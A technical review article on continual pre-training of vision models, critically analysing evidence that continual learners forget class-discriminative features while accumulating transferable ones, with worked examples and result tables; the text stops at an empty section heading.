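# Forgetting and transfer in continual pre-training of vision models: are class-discriminative features lost while transferable ones accumulate?

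## Continual pre-training and the two ways of testing a representation

Continual pre-training means training one neural network on a sequence of datasets so that it becomes a better starting point for later tasks. In computer vision, the datasets are collections of images, and a later task might be telling bird species apart. Continual pre-training is part of continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with training data arriving in stages. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a delivery robot deployed in sub-Saharan Africa after its vision model learned from North American and European scenes. The usual remedy is to retrain the model from scratch, which wastes computation. Continuing to train the existing model takes less computation but may overwrite what it learned earlier.

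An image classifier has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is nearly the whole network. It turns an image into a feature vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers that is also called the representation. The head is the last layer. It scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the features, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Weighted sums can only produce straight boundaries between classes (flat ones, in many dimensions), so the backbone has to produce feature vectors that straight boundaries can separate by class.

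Researchers usually split a labelled dataset into tasks by class. ImageNet-1K, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, might become ten tasks of 100 classes each. The network trains on the first task, then on the second without the first task's images, or with only a small stored subset of them, and so on. Training on the second task changes the same weights that the first one used, and the second task's objective does not penalise worse performance on the first. Accuracy on the first task then often drops steeply, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual baseline is joint training, in which the network trains on all the data together. Masip and colleagues report that sequential training without labels still performs worse than joint training, and that the gap widens as the number of tasks grows.

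Ordinary continual learning aims for a network that can handle every task so far, at any moment, without further training. Continual pre-training has a different goal, and *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (2022) describes two consequences: researchers update the pre-trained model before adapting it to particular tasks, and every evaluation therefore includes an extra round of training on the target task. Some loss on old tasks may therefore not matter much, provided the model still adapts well.

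Yoon, Hwang and Cao (2023) concluded in *Continual Learners are Incremental Model Generalizers* that a continual learner "tends to forget class-discriminative features while progressively accumulating transferable features". Class-discriminative features let a linear head separate particular classes without further training of the backbone. Transferable features help on tasks outside the training sequence. One feature, such as a fur detector, can be both, so the conclusion depends a good deal on how one measures the loss and the gain.

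### Three ways to pre-train

In supervised classification, the network computes a probability for every class, and the loss falls as the probability of the labeled class rises. Training therefore pulls images of one class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. Masip and colleagues describe the extreme case, neural collapse, in which all images of a class land on nearly the same point and the differences among them disappear, including differences that another task could have used. They also describe a "tunnel effect", in which the deeper layers compress the features into fewer and fewer dimensions, and more so when there are few classes. Supervised continual learners are especially prone to this effect because splitting a dataset into tasks leaves few classes in each.

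Contrastive learning needs no labels. It takes two altered copies of one photograph, cropped and recoloured at random (two "views"), and trains the network to give them similar feature vectors and to give other photographs different ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, minimise this loss for each view:

−log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

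Here q and k₊ are the feature vectors of two views of the same image. The sum runs over k₊ and K vectors from other images, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss favours close matches. In effect, the network has to pick the right image out of K + 1. The method, MoCo for short, computes the other images' vectors with a slowly moving average of the network's weights and keeps them in a queue. Because the average changes slowly, older vectors in the queue stay comparable with newer ones.

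Siamese methods such as SimSiam drop the other images and only match the two views. A network could match them perfectly by giving every image the same vector. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) prevents this by passing one view through a small extra network and blocking the training signal through the other view. A linear classifier on the resulting features got 67.7% of ImageNet right with the block and 0.1%, which is chance, without it. Papers on continual learning often call both kinds of method "contrastive", and the "contrastive" models of Yoon and colleagues are SimSiam models.

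Masked image modelling hides part of an image and trains the network to predict the missing part. The backbone is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector (a token), and passes information among the tokens through a stack of layers called blocks. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide 75% of the patches at random. Their backbone, MAE, processes only the visible patches, and a small second network (the decoder), which they discard after pre-training, fills in the missing pixels. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, hide 60% of the image in squares of 32 by 32 pixels and replace the decoder with a single linear layer. Their loss is the average absolute error on the hidden pixels. Neither loss involves classes or directly rewards the network for giving two images of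 cats similar representations.

### What one can measure

Suppose the network has finished training on task i and we want to measure its performance on task j. Output accuracy is the accuracy of the current backbone with the head it had when it trained on task j, without further training. Linear-probe accuracy is the accuracy after freezing the backbone and training a new linear head on task j's labelled images. Fine-tuning accuracy is the accuracy after training both a new head and the backbone on those images.

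Let a(i, j) be any of these accuracies, measured on task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 through i. After T tasks, backward transfer on task j is a(T, j) − a(j, j), the final accuracy minus the accuracy right after training on that task. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) reported the average over tasks. If accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, backward transfer is −15 points. When a is linear-probe accuracy, this fall is called representation forgetting.

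Sign conventions differ between papers. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) defines "negative backward transfer" as a(j, j) − a(T, j), so the same loss appears as +15, whereas Yoon and colleagues use almost the same name for a column in which positive numbers are gains. In what follows, negative backward transfer always means forgetting. Some papers instead measure the fall from the best accuracy the network ever had on the task, and others use relative forgetting, which divides the loss by the network's original gain from the task.

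The choice of test task matters as much as the choice of test. The task can be an earlier one from the training sequence or a held-out one that the network never trained on.

| | Old task | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy | Forgetting as most continual-learning benchmarks report it | Undefined, since no head for the task exists |
| Linear-probe accuracy | Representation forgetting, if it falls | Knowledge accumulation: the rise over an untrained network |
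| Fine-tuning accuracy | How well the network regains the task, given its labels | Transfer to a new task |

Most disagreements in this literature come from comparing different cells of this grid. "Forgetting" alone can refer to several cells. In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, it means that the updated model is less accurate than the original after both are fine-tuned on the same dataset, which is a much easier test to pass than a linear probe. The best-known comparison in Yoon and colleagues is between a linear probe on an old task and fine-tuning on a held-out one, so both the test and the task change. If the first score falls and the second rises, either change could be responsible, and finding out which requires the other two cells.

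### How an old task can fail without being lost

Output accuracy can collapse even when the representation loses no information. In an invented example, after the first task cats have feature vectors near (5, 1) and dogs near (1, 5), and the head uses the first number as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". If later training only swaps the two features, cats move to (1, 5) and dogs to (5, 1). The old head then labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and output accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Training a new linear head restores the accuracy, because the two classes are exactly as far apart as before.

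*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) uses a general form of this case to argue that the standard measure cannot distinguish a trivial rearrangement of the features from a real loss. It proposes measuring the drop in linear-probe accuracy instead. That seems better, but a linear probe also fails to detect some changes.

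In a second invented example, the middle of the backbone computes two quantities for each picture, size (s) and ear shape (t). There are two cats, with (s, t) equal to (1, 1) and (3, 1), and two dogs, with (1, −1) and (3, −1). After the first task, the last layer of the backbone passes both quantities on, so the feature vector is (s, t) and a horizontal line separates cats from dogs. A later task depends only on size, and training on it changes the last layer so that the second feature becomes s + 0·t. The cats are now at (1, 1) and (3, 3), and so are the dogs, so no linear head can get more than 50% accuracy.

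But the middle of the network still computes t, so a short fine-tuning on the four labelled pictures only needs to change one weight, from 0 to 0.5. This makes the second feature s + 0.5t. The cats move to (1, 1.5) and (3, 3.5), the dogs move to (1, 0.5) and (3, 2.5), and the diagonal line through (1, 1) and (3, 3) separates the two classes. Judged by the linear probe, the network had entirely forgotten the difference between cats and dogs, but fine-tuning fully recovers it.

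Small changes near the end of a network can substantially improve accuracy, at least in masked models that have not been through a task sequence. He, Chen and colleagues raised the ImageNet accuracy of a large masked autoencoder (MAE) from 73.5% to 81.0% by tuning only the last of its 24 blocks. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (2025) reports that tuning the last block of an MAE comes within 2% of the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

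Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. Even if the later task had also wiped out t in the middle of the network, fine-tuning could have relearned ear shape from the labels, given enough pictures, and the final accuracy might have been the same. This is a serious problem when the labelled dataset is large. He, Chen and colleagues trained the same large network on ImageNet from random weights and got 82.5%, against 84.9% when they started from MAE pre-training. Pre-training therefore raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, though training from scratch took 200 passes through the data and fine-tuning took 50. High fine-tuning accuracy on an old task is therefore weak evidence that the network kept anything, unless it is compared with the accuracy of a network trained on that task from random weights, or the test uses few labels.

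### Why the two tests rank models differently

Linear probing and fine-tuning can rank models differently. Xie and colleagues compared SimMIM with DINO, a siamese method, using backbones of the same size. SimMIM was ahead after fine-tuning on ImageNet, 83.8% to 82.8%, but more than 20 points behind with a linear probe, 56.7% to 78.2%. He, Chen and colleagues found that probe and fine-tuning results were "largely uncorrelated" across variants of MAE. In one ablation, deepening the decoder from one block to eight raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuning accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. They explain that the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstructing pixels. A deeper decoder handles more of the reconstruction, which leaves the backbone's final features more abstract and improves the probe result. Fine-tuning benefits less because it can readjust the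 backbone's last layers anyway.

A second reason, on the current account, is that a standard probe works from one vector for the whole image, and masked models do not gather their information in that vector. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) tests this with an attentive probe, which keeps the backbone frozen but learns how much weight to give each patch before classifying. All the models below have backbones of the same size, and the figures are percentages of ImageNet images classified correctly.

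| Model | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM (masked) | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |
| MAE (masked) | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| DINO (siamese) | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |

The fine-tuning figures come from the models' original papers, which used somewhat different training recipes, so the gaps are approximate. Recipes also affect probe results: SimMIM's own paper reports 56.7%, compared with 51.5% here. Even so, DINO gains almost nothing from the attentive probe, while MAE closes about half the gap to fine-tuning with its backbone unchanged. Averaging MAE's patches does not help (66.7%), so the probe has to learn which patches to weight. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) is consistent with this, finding that even single patches in a pre-trained MAE show some separation by class.

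Yoon and colleagues attribute the poor probe results of their masked models to features that contain little class information. That explanation is hard to maintain for MAE trained on all of ImageNet, because a frozen backbone with little class information could not reach 75.6% on a thousand classes. The attentive-probe figures do not show whether the explanation is right for a masked model trained on one task after another.

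Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues offer another explanation in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026). They passed real photographs and synthetic noise images through eight models and looked for directions in feature space that respond in the same way to both. Models trained with a masked objective had strong directions of this kind, which mostly encoded whether a patch was on the left or right, or at the top or bottom, of the image. DINO and a supervised model did not show this pattern. Removing these directions improved nearest-neighbour classification. But a trained linear head can learn to give a useless direction no weight, so positional noise probably explains poor nearest-neighbour scores better than it explains poor linear-probe scores.

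The low probe scores come mainly from masked models that predict raw pixels. CAPI, a masked model that predicts features, gets 81.5% with a linear probe in the same 2025 comparison, against 76.0% for an MAE of similar size. But Yoon and colleagues use MAE and SimMIM as their masked models, both of which predict raw pixels, so the discrepancy applies fully to their experiments.

The best current practice is to run several tests on the same models. *Growing to See* (2026) does this for MAE, using linear probes, non-linear probes and full fine-tuning. But fine-tuning takes more compute, and *Attention, Please!* notes that it is becoming rare in evaluations of large models. That paper's own comparison has no fine-tuning figures for recent models such as DINOv3. The surveyed work on continual learning without labels also relies mostly on linear probes and nearest neighbours, so the bottom row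 of the grid has few entries.

### Two claims in one sentence

The sentence from Yoon and colleagues makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. If class-discriminative features are lost, linear-probe accuracy on old tasks should fall as the sequence goes on, using the same labelled images for the probe each time. If accuracy stays level, the claim of loss is false, even if the old heads perform badly. The claim is also doubtful if probe accuracy falls just as far on held-out tasks, because the features would then have become less linearly separable in general, with no special loss of the old classes. Information that only a non-linear head or fine-tuning can recover does not count as a class-discriminative feature under the definition above, but "forget" would be a misleading word if that information survived.

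If transferable features accumulate, fine-tuning accuracy on held-out tasks should rise as the network trains on more tasks. A flat or falling curve would refute this, but a rising curve could also result from longer training, since a network trained on nine tasks has had far more training than a network trained on one. Showing accumulation therefore requires that the nine-task network outperform one trained for the same amount of time on a single task, and that some of its advantage come from the early tasks, not just the latest.

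## The ten-task ImageNet experiment behind the claim

Yoon and colleagues divided ImageNet-1K into ten tasks of 100 classes each, numbered T0 to T9. They trained a network on T0 through T8 in order and held out T9 for testing. They did this with three kinds of pre-training: supervised classification, SimSiam, and masked image modelling (SimMIM in most experiments, MAE in a few). The backbone was either ViT-B, a standard 12-block vision transformer, or Swin-T, a smaller transformer in which patches exchange information only within local windows. Supervised training lasted 60 epochs (passes through the data) per task, and label-free training lasted 100.

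According to the appendix, pre-training used only 10% of each task's images, about 13,000, while linear probes and fine-tuning used the task's full training set of about 128,000. This difference affects every ImageNet result below. Fine-tuning lasted 30 epochs. The network trained on about 0.8 million images, counting repeats, during supervised pre-training on T0, and on 3.8 million during the fine-tuning on T0 that was supposed to assess it, nearly five times as many.

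The pre-training was also very short by normal standards. Counted the same way, SimMIM training used 1.3 million images for one task and about 11.5 million for all nine. In the original SimMIM work, Xie and colleagues trained for 800 epochs on all of ImageNet-1K, or about a billion images. Even at the end of the sequence, the masked models had received roughly 1% of the usual training, so almost any further training on photographs should have improved them.

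Yoon and colleagues ran each sequence first without any protection against forgetting (the "base" model) and then with several methods meant to reduce it. SI, or synaptic intelligence, estimates how much each weight contributed to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. DER, or dark experience replay, stores some old images and the network's outputs for them, then trains the network to keep producing similar outputs. LUMP, which applies only to label-free training, blends stored images into new ones. DER and LUMP could store 200 images in total. If these were spread evenly over nine tasks, about 22 would come from T0, which has 100 classes.

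### Results on the first task

The main results table gives the accuracy on T0 at the end of the sequence and the change in that accuracy since the network finished training on T0. The change is listed under "Neg. BWT", with gains as positive numbers. Subtracting it from the final accuracy gives the accuracy right after training on T0. The base models classified the following percentages of T0's validation images correctly (guessing would get 1%).

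| | Probe after T0 | Probe after T8 | Fine-tuning after T0 | Fine-tuning after T8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.6 | 33.7 | 65.0 | 71.9 |
| SimSiam | 9.5 | 17.1 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| SimMIM | 12.7 | 17.5 | 59.9 | 73.2 |

Probe accuracy fell only for the supervised model, by 6.0 points. The task has 5,000 validation images, so the sampling error on that difference is about one point, too small to explain the fall. Relative forgetting can't be calculated exactly because Yoon and colleagues do not give the probe accuracy of an untrained network. Assuming that accuracy is at least 1%, the lowest plausible value, the supervised model lost at least 15% of what it had gained on T0.

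Probe accuracy rose by 7.6 points for SimSiam and 4.8 points for SimMIM, so the conclusion that "the continual learner" forgets class-discriminative features fits only one of the three objectives. The label-free models had few such features to lose, since their probe accuracies after T0, 9.5% and 12.7%, were very low even for 100 classes.

As the supervised model's probe accuracy on T0 fell, its fine-tuning accuracy on T0 rose by 6.9 points. The study's best-known comparison instead pairs the fall in probe accuracy on T0 with the rise in fine-tuning accuracy on T9, which suggests that the network gives up old tasks in exchange for new ones, but a graph of T0 alone would show the same pattern.

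The methods against forgetting made little difference to the drop in T0 probe accuracy under supervised pre-training. Each entry in this table gives the probe accuracy on T0 right after training on T0 and then after training on T8.

| | Supervised | SimSiam | SimMIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.6 → 33.7 | 9.5 → 17.1 | 12.7 → 17.5 |
| SI | 41.0 → 34.8 | 16.7 → 15.2 | 10.1 → 14.9 |
| DER | 40.5 → 34.6 | 11.2 → 14.8 | 7.1 → 6.2 |
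| LUMP | not applicable | 11.0 → 18.5 | 11.9 → 19.3 |

The supervised models' probe accuracy fell by 6.2 points with SI, 5.9 with DER and 6.0 without either, so the models with SI and DER finished about a point above the base model because they started about a point above it. Yoon and colleagues instead attribute the higher final accuracy to the methods preserving task-specific features. It is not very surprising that DER barely reduced the fall, given how few images it stored.

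The same caution applies to the largest fine-tuning gains. SimMIM with LUMP gained 21.3 points on T0, against 13.3 for the base model, and Yoon and colleagues describe this as strong backward transfer. But most of the difference comes from SimMIM with LUMP's lower start, since it rose from 53.8% to 75.1% while the base model rose from 59.9% to 73.2%.

### How much the numbers vary between runs

The ImageNet results have no error bars, but the SI rows allow a rough check of the variation between runs. SI penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so it should have no effect during T0, the first task. Right after T0, the base and SI models should therefore differ only by random variation. Their fine-tuning accuracies differ by 2.4 points for supervised training, 0.1 for SimSiam and 0.3 for SimMIM. Their probe accuracies differ by 1.4, 7.2 and 2.6 points, respectively.

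The 7.2-point difference is a problem for the claim that SimSiam's probe accuracy rises. The base model rose from 9.5% to 17.1%, while the SI model fell from 16.7% to 15.2%. The two should presumably have started at the same accuracy, but their starting points differ by nearly as much as the base model's whole rise. SimSiam with DER or LUMP started near 11% and improved, so there is probably some rise, but its size is very uncertain.

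The supervised fall looks more solid because it is about the same size in all three runs and several times the 1.4-point difference between the supervised starting points. SimMIM's probe accuracy rose in three of four runs. The exception, SimMIM with DER, is odd because it had the worst final probe accuracy in the table (6.2%) and still gained 19.6 points on fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning accuracy on T0 rose in all eleven ImageNet runs. That is the most consistent result in the study.

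### CIFAR-100 and the order of the tasks

The supervised model's drop in accuracy does not appear on CIFAR-100, which Yoon and colleagues split into ten tasks of ten classes. Its probe accuracy on T0 was 70.3% both after training on T0 and at the end. Over the same period, probe accuracy on T0 rose from 39.8% to 45.7% for SimSiam and from 61.9% to 73.0% for the masked model. Yoon and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 shows less forgetting because its images are simpler and less varied. They may be right, but they don't test this, and the two experiments also differ in the number of classes per task.

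Yoon and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with three random task orders. They report that the supervised model's probe accuracy on the first task changed by an average of 0.03 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This change seems almost too small. Each task has 1,000 test images, so changes of 0.0, 0.0 and 0.1 points would produce those figures, meaning that eight further rounds of training moved the score by one image at most. Two networks with the same average accuracy normally differ on many more images than that, and their totals rarely match so closely three times in a row. Yoon and colleagues do not comment on this. The result doesn't support the claim of loss, but it is not very convincing evidence of perfect retention either.

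In the same three runs, the masked model's probe accuracy rose by an average of 10.0 points (standard deviation 1.2) and its fine-tuning accuracy by 20.9 (standard deviation 1.9). Supervised fine-tuning accuracy rose by only 1.8 points (standard deviation 1.6). So task order does not seem to matter much for the masked model's gains. For supervised training on CIFAR-100, both the loss and the gain are close to zero. There is no equivalent check on ImageNet.

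### Results on the held-out task

Most of the evidence for T9 is in graphs without printed values. Fine-tuning accuracy on T9 rises with sequence length for supervised training, SimSiam and SimMIM, and SimMIM does best. It also rises when supervised training is combined with SI or DER. Yoon and colleagues describe this cautiously in the published abstract, writing that fine-tuning performance "increases gradually" without noticeable degradation.

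The linear probe on T9 would be more informative about the claim of loss, because it would show whether the supervised models' fall in accuracy is specific to the old classes. The figure that should show this is labeled inconsistently. Its caption describes accuracies on T9 after T0 and after T8, but the axis labels in the published version refer to T0, and the figure has no printed values to check against the table. The text reports only that supervised models had higher probe accuracy on T9 than the label-free ones, not whether that accuracy rose or fell over the sequence.

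The only printed T9 accuracies come from a different experiment. Yoon and colleagues pre-trained networks on T0 to T4 with 10% of the images, then fine-tuned them with labels on the full training sets of T5, T6, T7 and T8 in turn. After each of these tasks, they measured fine-tuning accuracy on T9. The figures below leave out the variants with GLAD, the fine-tuning method they propose.

| Pre-training on T0 to T4 | After T5 | After T6 | After T7 | After T8 |
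|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.6 | 69.1 | 75.1 | 77.8 |
| SimMIM | 68.3 | 72.2 | 77.4 | 80.1 |
| MAE | 42.2 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 71.2 |

The gains are large, but every row includes the same supervised training from T5 on, so the table does not measure the effect of continued masked pre-training. Each new task also added 128,000 labelled images, twice as many as the first five tasks combined. The two masked models started 26 points apart, far more than the gap between SimMIM and supervised training. Different backbones may explain this, since the table does not name them and the study used MAE with ViT-B elsewhere. Either way, "masked models transfer best" is too broad a summary of these figures.

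Yoon and colleagues also froze either the two lowest or the two deepest layers after T0, continued training to T8, and measured fine-tuning accuracy. Freezing either pair clearly reduced the gain for the supervised model but made little difference for an MAE with a ViT-B backbone. So the supervised gain depends on continued changes at both ends of the network, but this result doesn't show whether those changes add features or only make the weights easier to fine-tune.

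Different learning rates also weaken the comparison between objectives. Yoon and colleagues searched for the best rates for each objective separately and fine-tuned the masked models at ten times the rate of the supervised ones. Tuning each objective separately is normal practice, and using one rate for all of them would have been unfair in a different way. But SimMIM's 1.3-point lead over supervised training on T0 (73.2% against 71.9%) is smaller than the 2.4-point difference between two supervised runs that should have been equivalent.

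### More tasks or more images

By the end of T8, a network had trained on about 115,000 images, nine times as many as after T0, and for nine times as long. Either difference could explain the rise in fine-tuning accuracy.

The study has no joint-training control that would separate these. The top rows of its main table report networks pre-trained on all of ImageNet-1K or on the larger ImageNet-22K, which reach about 87% on T0 with either test. Those networks trained on at least eleven times as many images as the continual learners, so they show what a well-trained backbone can do but don't isolate how much accuracy is lost by training on the tasks in sequence. A proper control would train one network on the same 115,000 images in random order for the same number of steps. It would probably do better than the sequential network, and only partly because it forgets less, as *Forgetting, plasticity,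 and co-observation* (2026) argues from a small experiment on handwritten digits.

*On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which shares a co-author, Yue Cao, with the continual-learning study, provides some of the missing evidence for SimMIM. Its experiments varied the number of images and the length of training independently. The smallest backbone got 83.2% on ImageNet after pre-training on 10% of the dataset's images and 84.1% after pre-training on all of them, using the best training length in each case. Quadrupling the number of training steps on the same 10% of images raised that backbone's fine-tuning accuracy on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, from 75.2% to 76.3%.

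These effects are much smaller than the 13.3 points that SimMIM gained on T0 in the continual-learning study. But the scaling study starts at about the scale where the continual-learning study ends. Its smallest dataset had 128,000 images, and its shortest run processed about 256 million images, counting repeats, compared with 11.5 million for the whole nine-task sequence. Accuracy usually improves fastest early in training, so extra images and steps should matter more for networks that have had so little training.

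The same paper has a smaller result that may be the most relevant. Xie and colleagues compared pre-training on 100 ImageNet classes with pre-training on a random 10% of images from all 1,000 classes, which gives nearly the same number of images. The training loss and fine-tuning performance were almost identical. If class variety makes so little difference to SimMIM, a task of 100 new classes may help about as much as another 13,000 images of the old ones.

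Longer training cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Xie and colleagues trained a medium-sized backbone for longer on 10% of ImageNet, its score on ADE20K, a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a scene, fell from 44.2 to 42.1. They attribute such falls to overfitting. A network that trained nine times as long on T0's 13,000 images might well overfit and end up worse than one that moved on to new tasks. That would show that new images help, but not whether the network that moved on had kept anything it learned from the early ones.

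### Missing baselines

Yoon and colleagues do not report the fine-tuning accuracy of an untrained network either. With 128,000 labelled images per task, such a network could learn a lot in 30 epochs. It would probably score below the 57% to 65% of the networks that had trained on T0, but by an unknown amount. The size of this gap matters most for the label-free models, because their low probe accuracy leaves it unclear whether they learned anything useful from T0.

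Pre-training does not always beat training from scratch. In an ImageNet comparison in *Energy-Inspired Self-Supervised Pretraining for Vision Models* (2023), a small vision transformer reached 79.6% accuracy after 300 epochs of training from scratch. The same network reached only 78.3% after 400 epochs of MAE pre-training and 100 of fine-tuning. Another 100 epochs of fine-tuning raised that to 80.2%.

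Comparisons with untrained networks are now common in some neighbouring fields. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of muscle signals, compared pre-trained networks with randomly initialised copies and found the pre-trained version more accurate in only 106 of 171 cases. For models of brain signals, *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can raise scores without increasing the average advantage over a randomly initialised network. Muscle and brain signals are very different from photographs, but the same comparison would have been just as useful on T0 and T9.

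### New features or a better starting point

Even a clear benefit over an untrained network would not show that the pre-trained network had accumulated features, because some starting weights are easier to fine-tune than others for reasons that have little to do with what the network can recognise.

The clearest example, *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023), uses no training data. It sets the initial weights of a transformer's attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, to resemble the patterns found in trained networks. This raised the accuracy of a very small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 from 60.9% to 67.3%. That 6.4-point gain is about as large as the supervised model's 6.9 points on T0, although the network had learned no visual features beforehand. The benefit depends heavily on the training recipe. On ImageNet it was 2.8 to 4.1 points with a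 150-epoch recipe, but only about half a point with a different 300-epoch recipe. The continual-learning study fine-tuned for only 30 epochs, and a good starting point should help most when training is short.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, got a similar result with training data that contain nothing visual. They trained vision transformers to fill in missing symbols in strings of balanced brackets, bypassing the layer that normally takes in image patches, and then trained them on images in the usual way. The bracket training used 1% as many examples as the ImageNet training. It raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2% and on STL-10, a smaller set of photographs, from 60.5% to 66.5%. Some of the benefit remained after full ImageNet pre-training and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 89.2% with bracket training and 87.5% without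 it. If whatever the network learned from brackets counts as a transferable feature, the term covers any change that makes later training go better, and the claim that transferable features accumulate becomes true almost by definition.

A network can also gain much of the benefit of pre-training without inheriting the features. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) trains a new network to imitate only the attention patterns of a pre-trained one while learning its own features. This matched ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. It did not work well when the pre-training and target data came from different datasets, so it is unclear how it would do on T9, which has new classes but the same kind of photographs.

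There is also good evidence that networks reuse visual features from pre-training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) cut the target images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps colours and fine texture. The benefit of pre-training shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the network had been reusing visual features. Some benefit remained even for chest X-rays and line drawings, mostly in the speed of training. In *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the early layers of fine-tuned transformers keep invariances from pre-training, meaning that certain changes to an image still leave a layer's output the same. Since T9's photographs closely resemble those of T0 to T8, feature reuse probably accounts for a good part of the gain, but the experiment gives no way to estimate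 how much.

Two of the study's results suggest that ease of training does play a role. On CIFAR-100, the SimSiam model right after T0 scored 39.8% with a linear probe but only 36.7% after fine-tuning. With SI, the scores were 46.3% and 42.8%. Fine-tuning could have matched the probe by training only the head and leaving the backbone unchanged, so its lower scores reflect poor optimisation rather than missing features. Better optimisation may therefore explain part of the later 12.6-point rise in the base model's fine-tuning accuracy.

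A theoretical result is consistent with this. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) derives the exact test error of fine-tuning for diagonal linear networks, a highly simplified model. In this model, whether fine-tuning reuses the pre-trained features, refines them or does both depends on the scale of the initial weights and on how that scale differs between early and late layers. If this holds for transformers, which is far from certain, a long training sequence could change fine-tuning accuracy by changing the scale of the weights as well as what they encode.

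### The same pattern without a sequence of tasks

Probe accuracy can fall while fine-tuning accuracy rises even when a network trains on only one task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, saved copies of a network at different points in one ordinary supervised training run and tested each copy on other datasets. In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on classifying handwritten digits from MNIST.

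| | After 5 epochs | After 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 70.2 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, linear probe | 96.5 | 88.5 |
| MNIST, fine-tuning | 99.3 | 99.5 |

The fine-tuning gain is tiny here because MNIST is so easy. But Deng and colleagues also pre-trained on ImageNet and tested on nine other datasets. Probe accuracy generally peaked partway through training, while fine-tuning accuracy generally kept rising with the network's ImageNet accuracy. As the network specialised in its own classes, its final features became less useful to a linear head on other data, but its weights became a better starting point for fine-tuning.

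For a network that has since trained on eight other tasks, T0 is similar to a foreign dataset. The supervised fall from 39.6% to 33.7% might be the same kind of specialisation, in which the network adapts its last layers to its current classes at the expense of all others. If so, the network need not have forgotten anything particular to T0, and probe accuracy on T9 should fall as well. However, Deng and colleagues never tested a task on which the network had previously trained. Here the network started T1 with features fitted to T0's classes, and losing that fit is forgetting in the ordinary sense. The T9 probe would help to decide between these explanations.

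Yoon and colleagues acknowledge one limit of their experiment, which is that fewer than ten tasks are not enough to evaluate lifelong learning. Their T9 figures suggest that the gains may be slowing. In the experiment with full training sets, the supervised network gained 4.5 points from T6, 6.0 from T7 and 2.7 from T8, and the gain from T8 was also the smallest for SimMIM and MAE. But there are only three steps to compare, each with different classes, so one cannot tell whether accuracy was about to level off.

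## What attention patterns show, and a fine-tuning method built on them

Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise in fine-tuning accuracy to changes in the network's attention layers. Attention is the only operation in a vision transformer that moves information between image patches, each of which is represented by a token. An attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with different learned parameters. ViT-B has 12 heads in each layer.

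### Distance and entropy

Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that patch i gives to patch j in one head, d(i, j) the distance between the two patches in the image, and N the number of patches. Yoon and colleagues compute two quantities for each head:

attention distance = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · d(i, j)

attention entropy = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

A head with low distance is local, so patches attend mostly to their neighbours. Low entropy means that a head is concentrated and each patch attends to only a few others, near or far.

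Suppose an image has four patches in a two-by-two square, each with sides of length 1. The top-left patch is at distance 0 from itself, 1 from the patch on its right, 1 from the patch below and 1.41 from the diagonally opposite patch. The table gives the top-left patch's attention distance and entropy for four sets of attention weights, with the weights in each set listed in the same order as these distances.

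| Weights | Distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy, although their attention is at opposite extremes of distance. Averaging distance over patches also hides a difference. If all four patches put their whole weight on the top-left one, the head's average distance is 0.85, the same as if every patch had spread its weight evenly.

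### How attention changed over the sequence

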